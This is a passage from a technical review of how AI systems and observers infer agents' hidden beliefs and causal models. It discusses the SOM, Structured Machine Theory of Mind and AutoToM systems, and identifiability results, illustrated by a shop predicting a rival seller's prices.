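Cao and colleagues define the graph's starting variables as the modeller's observations, not the opponent's. This makes little difference in the guessing game, where everyone sees all the past choices, but it matters more when the modeller and the opponent see different things. Suppose the shop can't see the rival's demand signal but reads an industry forecast that usually matches that signal. A graph with an arrow from the forecast to the rival's price would predict the price fairly well, but it would also imply that changing the forecast would change the price, which is false if the rival never reads the forecast.

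The counts used to decide which intermediate variables to keep are also weak evidence. A variable's count goes up whenever the language model proposes it again, whether or not it has led to a correct prediction. A plausible but false explanation can therefore survive because the language model keeps proposing it.

Correct predictions can also lead SOM to store false explanations. For example, SOM might explain the seller's price by supposing that the seller copies last week's. If the signals in different weeks are independent, this prediction is right half the time, and SOM stores the false reasoning whenever it is right. The better explanation, that the price follows the signal, is right in 74% of weeks, so the store could fill up with examples of both. SOM adds nothing to the store after a wrong prediction, but its algorithm has no step for removing earlier examples.

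Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the functional dependencies in their graphs from observation and have not verified them as mechanisms of the opponent's thinking. They suggest testing them through controlled interactions, which would mean changing what an opponent sees and checking whether the opponent responds as the graph predicts.

### Training on known beliefs

Nobody knows what GPT-4o's opponents believed, so SOM's intermediate variables could not be checked against those beliefs. Doering and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated pedestrians, whose beliefs and preferences are recorded. Their system, Structured Machine Theory of Mind, uses the belief-desire-intention graph that generates the pedestrians' behaviour, so it doesn't have to discover a graph.

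A neural network learns to reverse this process. It estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. It estimates beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since a pedestrian who used to visit a café and has stopped may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination from these estimates and the observed part of the current route. The prediction step has no direct access to the earlier walks, so they can affect the prediction only through the estimates of preferences and beliefs.

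Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with eight different patterns of belief. They then tested it on 480 new walks by the same pedestrians and 480 by pedestrians it had never encountered. The table shows how often each method picked the right destination out of 24 after seeing half the route:

| Method | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
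| Most-visited places only | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Current route only | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| Current route and earlier walks | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| The same, also trained on beliefs and preferences | 31.5% | 27.5% |
| Structured Machine Theory of Mind | 36.3% | 36.1% |
| Bayesian predictor that knows how pedestrians choose routes | 34.8% | 40.4% |

The most informative comparison is with the fourth method, which learns from the same recorded beliefs and preferences as the structured system but can use the earlier walks directly in its final step. Halfway through a walk, the structured system was right 34.4% of the time for pedestrians whose patterns of belief appeared in the training data and 38.0% for those whose patterns did not, compared with 28.5% and 28.8% for the fourth method.

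This advantage may not be reliable. When Doering and colleagues retrained both systems from five random starting points, the unstructured one was right 25.3% of the time and the structured one 19.6%. They conclude that the structure is useful mainly because users can edit the estimated beliefs and preferences and see how the prediction changes, rather than because it makes predictions more accurate.

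The Bayesian predictor shows how much it helps to know the right structural function. It uses the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path to their destination. Given a familiar pedestrian's whole route, it is right 93.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for Structured Machine Theory of Mind, which had to learn how routes relate to destinations from the training data.

### Recovering and editing beliefs

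The network estimated beliefs much less accurately than its predictions of the destination might suggest. It was right 76.1% of the time about whether a pedestrian thought a place was open. Always guessing "open" would have been right 86.5% of the time, because pedestrians thought a place was closed in only 13.5% of cases across the eight patterns of belief.

The network does find some false beliefs, though, which always guessing "open" would never do. Doering and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of closed places that the network finds with the share of its "closed" guesses that are right. The network scored 0.33 at the end of training. In a separate comparison, adding pedestrians with many more false beliefs raised the score from 0.39 to 0.52, so the low score is partly due to a shortage of examples.

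These poor estimates hardly affect the predicted destinations. When Doering and colleagues removed beliefs from the network, its accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point, whereas removing preferences reduced it substantially. So a system can predict where pedestrians are going with little information about their beliefs, at least when false beliefs are uncommon.

Editing the estimates tests more directly whether they affect predictions as intended. Doering and colleagues first replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for a single category, such as food, halfway through the walk. For familiar pedestrians, the predicted probability of a destination in that category rose by an average of 34 percentage points. They then tried a milder edit, substituting the average preferences that the network had inferred for pedestrians who wanted that category. This raised the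 probability by 13.5 points for new pedestrians.

Next, they changed the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian thought the true destination was closed and similar places were open. The network's predicted probability for the true destination fell, as it should, but by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, it would fall to zero, because pedestrians never head for places they believe are closed.

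The evidence for the effect is also uneven. Walks by the same pedestrian are not independent, and when Doering and colleagues allowed for this by averaging each pedestrian's results, the fall was clear only for new pedestrians. The probability of similar places rose by about 0.6 points in both groups, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

Part of the explanation is that the network is still given the first half of the walk, which leads towards the original destination because the pedestrian set out believing the place was open. On the familiar pedestrians' walks, the edit had a larger effect, a fall of 2.0 points, when the network was given only a quarter of the route.

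In a stricter test, Doering and colleagues made the same edits in the simulator and let the simulated pedestrian choose a new destination. They then checked whether the network's new prediction matched the pedestrian's choice.

| Edit | Exact match | New destination among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 6–9% | 35–37% |
| Preferences | 9–22% | 33–47% |

Random guessing would give about 4% and 21%. The network does better, but would usually be wrong about what a particular pedestrian would do after a change of belief. When false beliefs were rare, marking the original destination as closed did not reduce its predicted probability in this test.

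Outside a simulator, there are no recorded beliefs to train on, so Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence. Past destinations could indicate preferences. For beliefs, researchers could look for people who change their route only after an operator announces a service disruption. The time of the announcement would show roughly when their beliefs changed, although the evidence about any one person would be noisy.

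### Bayesian inverse planning

The Bayesian predictor in the pedestrian tests uses Bayesian inverse planning. The observer first works out how an agent would act if it had certain beliefs and goals, assuming it chooses reasonably well. After seeing what the agent does, the observer uses Bayes' rule to find which beliefs and goals make that action likely.

For an observation s, a belief b and an action a, with the goal known, the calculation is:

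P(b given s and a) = P(b given s) × P(a given b and the goal) ÷ the sum of the same product over all possible beliefs

Suppose the seller sees a strong signal and charges the high price. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a belief that demand is high and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a belief that it is low. The probability that the seller believes demand is high is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. The abduction step in a counterfactual uses the same arithmetic.

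In the planning part of the method, the observer derives P(a given b and the goal) from the agent's goal and world model instead of from a record of past behaviour. In the seller's world model, the high price brings in more revenue when demand is high and less when it is low. If the seller picks the better price 80% of the time, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The advantage of planning is clear when circumstances change. After the $3 tax, the high price is better whatever the demand, so the seller charges it with probability 0.8 under either belief. The price then contains no information about the belief, and the probability that the seller believes demand is high stays at 0.9, the value based on the signal alone. An observer who kept using the old error rates would still estimate it at 0.97.

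When an agent has several hidden mental states, the observer finds the probability of one by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it. The calculation can cover several moments in time and include one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. In each case, someone has to decide which mental states to include.

### Choosing the mental variables automatically

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this decision. It answers questions about a described situation, such as what somebody believes or wants. It first extracts a timeline of states, actions and statements from the description. The language model then proposes the simplest set of mental variables that could answer the question, using only the latest moment.

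For each hidden variable, the language model suggests a few possible values, and AutoToM discards the unlikely ones. The language model also estimates the probability of each variable given its direct causes. AutoToM combines these estimates using ordinary arithmetic, as in the calculation for the seller. It scores the result with the formula:

U = −H − α × (number of hidden mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, and α is a fixed penalty for each variable. If the score is high enough, AutoToM gives its answer. Otherwise, it tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another agent's mind, and keeps the addition that raises the score most. If no addition raises the score enough, it includes an earlier moment and tries again.

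In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague replaces it with almond milk while Noor is busy, and Noor makes a cappuccino with it. Which milk does Noor think is in the jug? AutoToM's first model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The revised model gives a probability of 0.9 to oat milk, the correct answer, since Noor doesn't know about the swap. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the revision is worthwhile if the total penalty for the added variables is less than 0.53.

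Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about people's mental states, with GPT-4o as its language model. The other systems in the table are GPT-4o alone and two models trained to reason at length before answering:

| Question set | AutoToM | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 73.1% |
| BigToM | 86.9% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 86.9% |
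| MMToM-QA | 83.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 64.7% |
| MuMA-ToM | 81.4% | 63.6% | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5% | 50.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Average | 82.4% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 73.9% |

AutoToM greatly improves on GPT-4o alone, which suggests that the method adds something to the language model it uses. Its lead over the reasoning models depends heavily on MMToM-QA, which has unusually long descriptions of people moving around a home. Without MMToM-QA, its average is 82.3%, compared with 79.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All of these language models are now well behind the best ones, so the comparison may be different today.

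Earlier systems for Bayesian inverse planning with language models did much worse across the five sets, with BIP-ALM averaging 42.1% and LIMP 48.9%. Both used mental variables written by hand for one kind of problem, and they performed poorly on others. Choosing variables to suit each question seems important for handling varied situations.

AutoToM's probabilities also resemble people's judgements. In two classic psychology experiments, volunteers watched a figure move around a grid and judged its goals, desires and beliefs. When the figure could see only part of the grid, AutoToM's estimates correlated with the volunteers' judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. This is evidence that AutoToM interprets behaviour as people do, but it doesn't show that either is right, because the figure has no beliefs beyond those the experimenters assign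 to it.

The inferences can be useful in practice. In a simulated home, a helper watched another agent set a table or wash dishes and tried to help. When the helper used AutoToM to infer the agent's goal, the pair finished 27.7% faster than the agent would have alone. The improvement was 6.8% when GPT-4o inferred the goal directly and 6.3% when the helper chose a goal at random.

One weakness of AutoToM is that the score it uses to choose a model is higher for more confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the seller charges the low price after a strong signal. Under the true process model, the probability that the seller believed demand was high is 0.69, and the entropy of this answer is 0.89 bits. Under a false model in which the seller never misreads the signal, the probability is 1 and the entropy is zero. Both models have one hidden mental variable, so the false model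 would score higher. Restricting models to standard kinds of mental variable limits this problem but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues note that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise a relevant variable and chooses a model without it.

### What each system assumes and learns

The three systems divide the work between their designers, the data and a language model in different ways:

| | SOM | Structured Machine Theory of Mind | AutoToM |
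|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mental variables | A language model proposes them after each move | The designers fix them in advance | A language model selects them for each question from a few standard kinds |
| Source of the structural functions | A language model, guided by stored examples | A neural network, trained on simulated walks | A language model's probability estimates |
| What it learns about a particular agent | A store of successful predictions | Estimated preferences and beliefs | Probable mental states in the described situation |
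| Evidence that the inferred beliefs are right | None beyond successful predictions and play | Comparison with the simulator's records | Comparison with the question writers' answers and people's judgements |

AutoToM can answer a question about an agent it has never encountered because it relies on the language model's general knowledge of how people behave, but its answer may be wrong if the agent is unusual. SOM can learn an opponent's peculiarities from its moves, but it needs repeated play. Structured Machine Theory of Mind needs the most information, since its training data must include the true beliefs and preferences of many agents.

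Suppose a shop used each system to predict its rival's prices. In ordinary weeks, all three could learn or guess that a strong signal tends to lead to a high price. Predicting prices after the $3 tax would be harder. SOM would retrieve examples from before the tax, in which weak signals led to low prices, and its language model would have to infer that they no longer apply. A network trained on untaxed sellers, like that of Doering and colleagues, would have no variable for the tax and would keep predicting the old prices. AutoToM could account for the tax if the description mentioned it, provided that its language model correctly predicted how a seller with lower margins would respond.

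## How much of the decision process can behaviour alone reveal?

The systems in the previous section all learned from limited data, but even unlimited records of behaviour would not settle what the agents believed. If the shop had unlimited records of its rival's signals and prices, it would know the rival's policy exactly, but not how the rival gets from signal to price, because many different processes lead to the same policy.

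The shop can learn more by watching several actions that depend on the same belief, or by following one action over time. Both methods require assumptions about the seller, and the shop can't confirm all of them from its records.

### Rival models of the seller

Every model in this table gives a high price with probability 0.74 after a strong signal and 0.26 after a weak one:

| Model | Misreads the signal | Slips in pricing | High price under do(B=1) |
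|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Error rates swapped | 20% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Never misreads | 0% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Never slips | 26% | 0% | 1 |
| No belief | One error rate of 26% | | No such variable |

Collecting more records can't distinguish these models, and neither could controlling the signal, because all five respond to it in the same way. Their predictions differ when something else, such as the trade magazine's forecast, changes the belief.

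The records don't show where the errors occur because they determine only the product (1 − 2β) × (1 − 2α), where β is the probability of a misreading and α is the probability of a slip. This product is 0.48 in both the original model (0.8 × 0.6) and the swapped one (0.6 × 0.8).

In *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) built a similar trade-off into a simulated retina. In one of two copies, they blocked 40% of the connections from the light-sensing cells to the next layer, then strengthened the rest to keep the average input the same. The two copies responded similarly when they fixed the voltage of one light-sensing cell, but the differences between the copies were about three times as large when they fixed the strength of the connections.

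The records also can't show whether a belief exists at all. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, give a general rule for simplifying graphs with hidden variables. The rule deletes every arrow into a hidden variable and draws an arrow from each of that variable's causes to each of its effects. The new graph can produce exactly the same observations as the old one, and even experiments on the visible variables can't distinguish the two. For the seller, the rule turns S → B → A into S → A and leaves B as one more source of noise in the price.

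This rule assumes that the hidden belief can take any number of values. If the shop knows that the belief has only two, the records can sometimes rule out the possibility that the signal affects the price only through the belief. Suppose the signal can be weak, medium or strong, and the price is mostly low after weak signals, mostly middling after medium ones and mostly high after strong ones. If the signal acted only through a two-valued belief, the prices after each signal would be a mixture of the same two patterns, one for each belief, and no two patterns can be mixed to produce all three results.

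Removing the noise doesn't reveal the intermediate steps. Orujlu and colleagues give the example of one system that computes x × (y + z) and another that computes (x × y) + (x × z). Similarly, a seller might forecast revenue by multiplying the price by the total number of customers, or by calculating the revenue from new and regular customers separately and adding the two. Both methods give the same forecast for every price and every number of customers, so nobody could tell from the forecasts whether the seller calculates the total number of customers.

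Even if there is an intermediate variable, the records don't show what it represents. The shop could redefine B=1 to mean that the seller thinks demand is low, and change the error rates to 90% and 80%, and every prediction about prices would stay the same. B might also be a goal, such as a high profit on each sale this week, in which case a magazine's forecast of strong demand might not affect it. Orujlu and colleagues prove more generally that, without interventions on the hidden variables in their models, the functions that involve those variables are identifiable only up to a relabelling or change of scale.

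### Why tests of independence don't settle the graph

Researchers often try to recover a causal graph by testing which variables are independent of one another. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences, in which case these tests can't distinguish them. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of such tests, gives a standard example with three graphs. With the seller's variables, they are:

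- S → B → A
- S ← B → A
- S ← B ← A

In all three, the signal and the price are related, but they are independent once we know the belief.

The graphs imply different effects for interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain with its reverse, and with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 their chain is the seller's process model. In that chain, setting the signal to strong gives a high price with probability 0.74. In the reversed chain the signal is an effect of the price, so setting it leaves the probability of a high price at 0.5.

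The seller sees the signal before setting the price, which rules out the reversed chain but not the graph in which the belief comes first. The seller might decide that demand is high and then commission a customer survey that tends to confirm it. If the survey result is the signal, changing it would not affect the price.

We can identify some graphs by testing which variables are independent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where a collider is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them. In S → B ← A, for instance, the signal S and the price A are independent but become dependent once we condition on the belief B.

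If the shop can't see B, it can only test whether the signal and the price are related. They are, which rules out only the collider and any graph that doesn't connect them. Ansanelli and colleagues show that if we know which of two visible variables comes first, every possible graph belongs to one of two observational equivalence classes, however many hidden variables it contains.

More visible variables allow finer distinctions, though independence tests miss many of them. With three visible variables in a known order, independence tests can single out 10 of the 15 classes. With four, they can single out fewer than 10%. Ansanelli and colleagues find that most classes with four visible variables also imply inequalities that the data must satisfy, and these can rule out graphs that pass every independence test.

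For example, suppose the seller also decides whether to order extra stock, and the shop suspects that the signal affects the price only through this order. The seller's hidden optimism, which is unrelated to the signal, might affect both decisions. In 80% of weeks with a strong signal, the seller both orders extra stock and charges the high price. In 70% of weeks with a weak signal, it both orders extra stock and charges the low price.

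If the shop were right, the price would depend only on the order, the seller's optimism and noise. Extra stock would then lead to a high price in some weeks and a low price in the rest. Each kind of week would be as common after strong signals as after weak ones, so the two shares would add up to 100%. Here they add up to at least 150%, so the signal must affect the price in some other way.

The usual search methods also need assumptions. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of ways to learn causal graphs, Ni (2026) explains that the PC algorithm, a standard method, assumes there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that effects never cancel out in a way that makes related variables look independent. A strategic seller could violate faithfulness. A strong signal might raise its estimate of demand but also lead it to expect price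 cuts from competitors. If the two effects on its prices cancelled out, the prices would appear unrelated to the signal even though the seller uses it every week.

### Counterfactuals that a known policy leaves open

Suppose another rival charges the high price half the time, whatever the signal. It might ignore the signal and toss a fair coin to choose the price, or it might toss the coin to decide whether to follow the signal or do the opposite. Both processes give the high price a probability of 0.5 after either signal, so the rival's prices can't distinguish them, even if an experimenter controls the signal.

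In a week with a strong signal and a low price, we can ask whether the price would have been high if the signal had been weak. If the seller ignored the signal, the same toss would still have given a low price, so the probability is 0. If the seller used the coin to decide whether to follow the signal, the low price means that the seller was doing the opposite of what the signal suggested. A weak signal would then have led to a high price, so the probability is 1. Bareinboim and colleagues use these two functions to describe a patient who died after treatment. A perfect experiment would show that the treatment has no effect on the survival rate, but not whether this patient would have lived without it.

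The policy sometimes narrows the answer. The original seller is 48 percentage points more likely to charge the high price after a strong signal than after a weak one. If nothing hidden affects both the signal and the price, then in at least 48% of weeks a strong signal would lead to a high price and a weak one to a low price. So when a high price follows a strong signal, the probability that a weak signal would have led to a low price is at least 0.48 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.65. But when a low price follows a strong signal, the probability that a weak signal would have led to a high price could be anything from 0 to 1.

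This matters for questions of responsibility, such as whether a seller raised its price because of a competitor's message, but not if the shop only wants to predict next week's price.

Bareinboim and colleagues divide causal questions into three layers, which concern what we observe, what would happen if we intervened and what would have happened in a particular case. A layer collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that if we drew an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of any such collapse would be zero.

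Observations alone never determine what an intervention would do. However long we watch the seller, we could suppose that a hidden market mood sets both the signal and the price, producing matching pairs in 74% of weeks and mismatched pairs in the other 26%. Changing the signal would then have no effect on the price. By contrast, experiments do determine every counterfactual in a few special models, such as one in which the seller always follows the signal without error.

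The theorem rules out a general method for getting from one layer to the next, but particular questions may still be answerable, sometimes with extra assumptions. It applies even when every variable in the model is visible, so a hidden belief adds to a problem that already exists.

Ibeling and Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the gap remains even if we know the order in which the variables occur. It also shows that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to derive counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that even in simple models with n yes-or-no variables, the extra information needed to answer questions on a higher layer can grow in proportion to n².

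### Learning from several actions

The shop can rule out many of the rival models by watching a second decision. Suppose it sees each week whether the seller orders extra stock. The order follows the seller's belief except for an error in 5% of weeks, and these errors are independent of the other errors. For any two variables, let their agreement score be the share of weeks in which they match minus the share in which they differ.

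| Pair | Weeks that match | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and price | 74% | 0.48 |
| Signal and order | 86% | 0.72 |
| Price and order | 77% | 0.54 |

Each score is the product of two numbers, one for each variable, that measure how closely that variable agrees with the belief. These numbers are s for the signal, a for the price and o for the order. Then s × a = 0.48, s × o = 0.72 and a × o = 0.54, so a² = 0.48 × 0.54 ÷ 0.72 = 0.36. Therefore a = 0.6, which means the seller slips in its pricing in 20% of weeks, and do(B=1) gives a high price with probability 0.8. The model with swapped error rates no longer fits, because it has s = 0.6 and would need o = 1.2, but these numbers cannot exceed 1.

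With only the signal and the price, there is one equation for two unknowns. A third variable adds one unknown and two equations.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extends this reasoning using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Suppose a hidden variable with r possible values affects three visible variables, which are independent once we know the hidden one. Each visible variable has a table with one row for each hidden value, and the row gives the probabilities of the visible values. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the visible data determine how common each hidden value is and how it affects each visible variable.

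For a two-valued belief, the ranks must total at least 6. A yes-or-no action that depends on the belief has a rank of 2, so three such actions are enough. The shop could therefore use this method without seeing the signal if it saw three such actions. The signal can replace one of these actions because it, too, is independent of the others once we know the belief. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) gives related conditions for models in which visible variables, such as a signal, change the probabilities of the hidden values.

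Counting unknowns also shows why two actions are too few. Two yes-or-no actions have four possible combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, which are the probability of the belief and the probability of each action under each belief. With three actions, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. But having at least as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the data determine the unknowns. With a three-valued belief and four yes-or-no actions, there are 15 numbers and 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many sets of values fit the same data.

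The result is identification up to relabelling, since a² = 0.36 also allows a = −0.6, which swaps the meanings of B=0 and B=1. The identification is also generic, meaning that it holds except in special cases whose total probability is zero. For example, if the order didn't depend on the belief, its scores with the signal and the price would both be zero, and the calculation would divide by zero.

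The method makes the strong assumptions that the same belief lies behind all the agent's actions and that nothing else connects them. Suppose the tired employee who sets the price also places the order, and every mistaken order happens in a week with a pricing slip. The score for price and order rises to 0.70, and the shop would conclude that do(B=1) gives a high price with probability 0.84, when the true value is still 0.8.

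A fourth variable, such as whether the seller advertises, allows a partial check of whether one belief explains everything. If it does, the score for price and order times the score for signal and advertising must equal the score for signal and price times the score for order and advertising. The tired employee's linked mistakes would make these products unequal.

Allman and colleagues also assume that we know how many values the hidden variable has. More values generally require more evidence. They prove that five yes-or-no actions are enough for a belief with four values, and seven for one with eight. Actions with more options carry more information, so three actions with four options each would also be enough for a four-valued belief.

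All these results assume unlimited data. With two years of weekly records, each agreement score in the table would have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.09, so the shop could estimate the seller's error rates only roughly.

### Learning from behaviour over time

If the seller's beliefs last for more than a week, the shop may be able to learn from prices alone. Suppose the belief stays the same from one week to the next with probability 0.9, and the price follows it 80% of the time. The agreement score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.288 for consecutive prices and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.2304 for prices two weeks apart. Dividing the second score by the first gives 0.8, which measures how well the belief persists. Dividing 0.288 by 0.8 then gives a² = 0.36, as before.

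This is a hidden Markov model, in which the next hidden state depends only on the current one and each observation depends only on the state at that time. Given this week's belief, the prices from last week, this week and next week are independent of one another, so they can serve as three separate actions. Allman and colleagues show that, for almost all parameter values, a model with r hidden states can be identified from the probabilities of all sequences of 2r − 1 consecutive observations. For a two-valued belief, sequences of three are enough.

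The method works only if the seller's pricing rule stays the same and its prices don't affect what it later believes. A seller that charges a high price, sees how many customers buy and revises its view of demand would break the second condition. The method also fails for the original seller if the signals in different weeks are independent, because its prices would then be unrelated from week to week.

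The shop must also decide in advance how many hidden states to allow. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) notes that many models with hidden states can describe the same relationship between a system's inputs and outputs. A seller with one two-valued belief could equally well have extra states that don't affect its prices.

### Assumptions about functions and noise

The shop can also get a definite answer by restricting the functions in its model. If it assumed that the seller was as likely to misread a signal as to slip in its pricing, both rates would have to be 15.4%, and do(B=1) would give a high price with probability 0.85. The true probability is 0.8, so the assumption gives a precise but wrong answer. The shop couldn't detect the mistake from records of signals and prices.

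Ni describes restrictions that determine the direction of the arrows between visible variables. Suppose the shop sees a seller's published sales forecasts and its stock orders, but doesn't know which determines the other. The forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, and each order is the forecast plus a random extra amount spread evenly over the same range.

When the order is modelled as depending on the forecast, which is the true direction, the extra amount is unrelated to the forecast. When the forecast is modelled as depending on the order, the uncertainty about the forecast changes with the order. An order of 200 is possible only if the forecast was 100, while an order of 100 is possible with any forecast. This difference between the two directions shows that the forecast comes first.

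If both the forecasts and the extra amounts followed a normal distribution, this difference would disappear and the two directions would fit the data equally well. The method therefore assumes that the randomness in the agent's decisions isn't normally distributed. It also assumes that the effects are linear and that nothing hidden affects both variables. When the distribution is close to normal, detecting the difference may take a lot of data.

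The causal direction is also often identifiable if the effects are nonlinear and the noise is additive. If the effects are linear and the noise is normal, assuming that every variable has the same noise variance is enough, because variables further down a causal chain then vary more. This assumption depends on the units. A seller's forecasts and orders might have equally large errors when the shop counts both in single items, but not when it counts orders in boxes of twelve.

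These methods need data on the variables whose causal links they infer. When those variables are hidden, it can again be impossible to tell some causal graphs apart, even if each hidden variable has several visible effects. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) reports that in linear models with normally distributed noise, Markov-equivalent graphs of the hidden variables can produce identical data.

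### Several hidden beliefs

A seller might have one belief about demand and another about its competitors' prices. The results for a single hidden belief can't show that the seller has two. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) points out that one hidden variable with enough values can produce the same data as several. Two yes-or-no beliefs have four combinations, so a single belief with four values could take their place.

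In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) resolve this by assuming that each visible variable depends on only a few of the hidden ones. For example, the seller's stock orders might depend only on its belief about demand, its advertising only on its belief about competitors, and its prices on both. They prove that, under certain conditions, passive observation in a single environment generically identifies the hidden variables, the arrows between them and their effects on the visible variables, up to relabelling.

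The conditions are plausible for some of their intended applications, such as school tests, where each question requires a few skills that a pupil either has or lacks. For the seller, they would require that its beliefs are discrete, that each visible action reflects only some of them, and that its actions don't affect one another. A seller that raises its price because it has ordered too little stock would violate the last condition. The procedure for estimating the hidden graph also recovers only its Markov equivalence class, so it could show that the two beliefs are related without showing which affects the other.

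Beliefs held with varying degrees of confidence are harder to recover. Zhang, Wang and Gu note that continuous hidden variables can typically be identified only up to relabelling and a change of scale for each variable. The shop might be able to rank weeks by the seller's confidence in high demand, without knowing which end of the ranking meant high confidence. It couldn't tell whether that confidence was above 0.3, the point at which the seller should switch to the high price.

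Data from varied circumstances can make up for weaker assumptions about structure. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) identifies continuous hidden variables by comparing several environments. The processes that produce these variables must change enough between environments, and their noise must be additive. The shop could apply this to a chain of stores in towns with different demand and competition, provided that every store turned its beliefs into prices in the same way. Even then, the estimate of one belief could also depend on some of the other hidden variables that influence that belief.

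*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) instead follows one system over time while outside inputs change its hidden states. It shows that the data determine those states up to relabelling, scale and a constant shift if they include a period without inputs. For the seller, that period would be a run of weeks in which no magazine forecasts or announcements influenced its beliefs.

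## When do choices reveal the causal model the agent itself relies on?

The results so far concern the shop's process model of its rival. The rival also has a world model, which overestimates how many customers would pay $8. Decision theorists have asked whether an observer could recover a model like this, including its mistakes, from an agent's choices.

An observer can provably identify the causal model an agent relies on from enough choices of the right kind. Some of the theorems require the agent to choose between interventions, and others require it to choose after seeing different datasets. Computer scientists have instead shown that an agent that performs well in enough different circumstances must have an accurate world model.

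### Choosing between interventions

Halpern and Piermont suppose that an observer knows how an agent ranks all the actions it could take. An action sets one or more variables and can be conditional, as in "if demand is high, charge $8; otherwise, charge $5".

The observer can learn what the agent believes by finding an offer that the agent is indifferent to. Suppose demand is high, the seller is about to charge $8, and a wholesaler offers to fix its sales at exactly 80 units. If the seller cares about revenue and is indifferent to this offer, its world model must predict sales of 80 units without it. The seller would reject an offer to fix sales at 55 units, the true figure, because it expects $640 without the offer and $440 with it.

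This works if the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. Cancellation. Suppose two lists of actions contain the same interventions, the same number of times, in every possible situation. The agent can't prefer every action in the first list to its counterpart in the second.
2. Model uniqueness. The agent has no doubts about the structural functions. It is uncertain only about the exogenous variables.
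3. Definiteness. After any intervention, every other variable takes some value. In terms of choices, there is always at least one value at which the agent wouldn't mind having the variable fixed.
4. Centredness. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
5. Recursivity. The agent's choices never imply that two variables each affect the other, or that a longer chain of effects leads back to its start.

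The first axiom is the least intuitive. One pair of actions is "always charge $8" and "always charge $5". Another is "charge $8 if demand is high and $5 if it is low" and "charge $5 if demand is high and $8 if it is low". Whether demand is high or low, one action in each pair charges $8 and the other charges $5. If the seller thinks high demand has a probability of 0.5, it expects $440 and $400 from the first pair and $470 and $370 from the second. Both pairs total $840, so the seller can't expect more from both actions in one pair than from their counterparts in the other.

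Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they rank actions by expected utility for some acyclic causal model, probability distribution over the model's exogenous variables, and utility function. An observer could therefore use the axioms to test whether an agent chooses as if it had a causal model at all, before trying to identify that model.

### What indifference hides

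There may be several such models. Suppose a high price might also lead customers to complain, and the seller doesn't care about complaints. The seller is then indifferent between charging $8, charging $8 with complaints guaranteed, and charging $8 with complaints ruled out, so its choices are the same whether or not it thinks high prices cause complaints.

Halpern and Piermont restore uniqueness by strengthening the third axiom. After any intervention, each remaining variable must now have exactly one value at which the agent wouldn't mind having it fixed. The structural functions are then unique for every setting of the exogenous variables that the agent considers possible.

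The stronger axiom is demanding. A seller that wants only revenue violates it, because when price and revenue are both fixed, the seller doesn't care how many units it sells. Halpern and Piermont state that the axiom is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness, but this seller appears to be a counterexample to necessity. The seller's other choices still reveal how price affects sales and how sales affect revenue, and the ban on cycles then rules out any effect of revenue on sales. The more serious problem is variables, such as complaints, that don't affect anything the agent wants.

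### Betting on the effects

Bets can make an agent care about a variable that would otherwise not matter to it. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, considers an agent that first chooses which variables to set and then bets money on the others. He defines one variable as a cause of another if changing the first alters the agent's bets on the second while interventions hold every other variable fixed.

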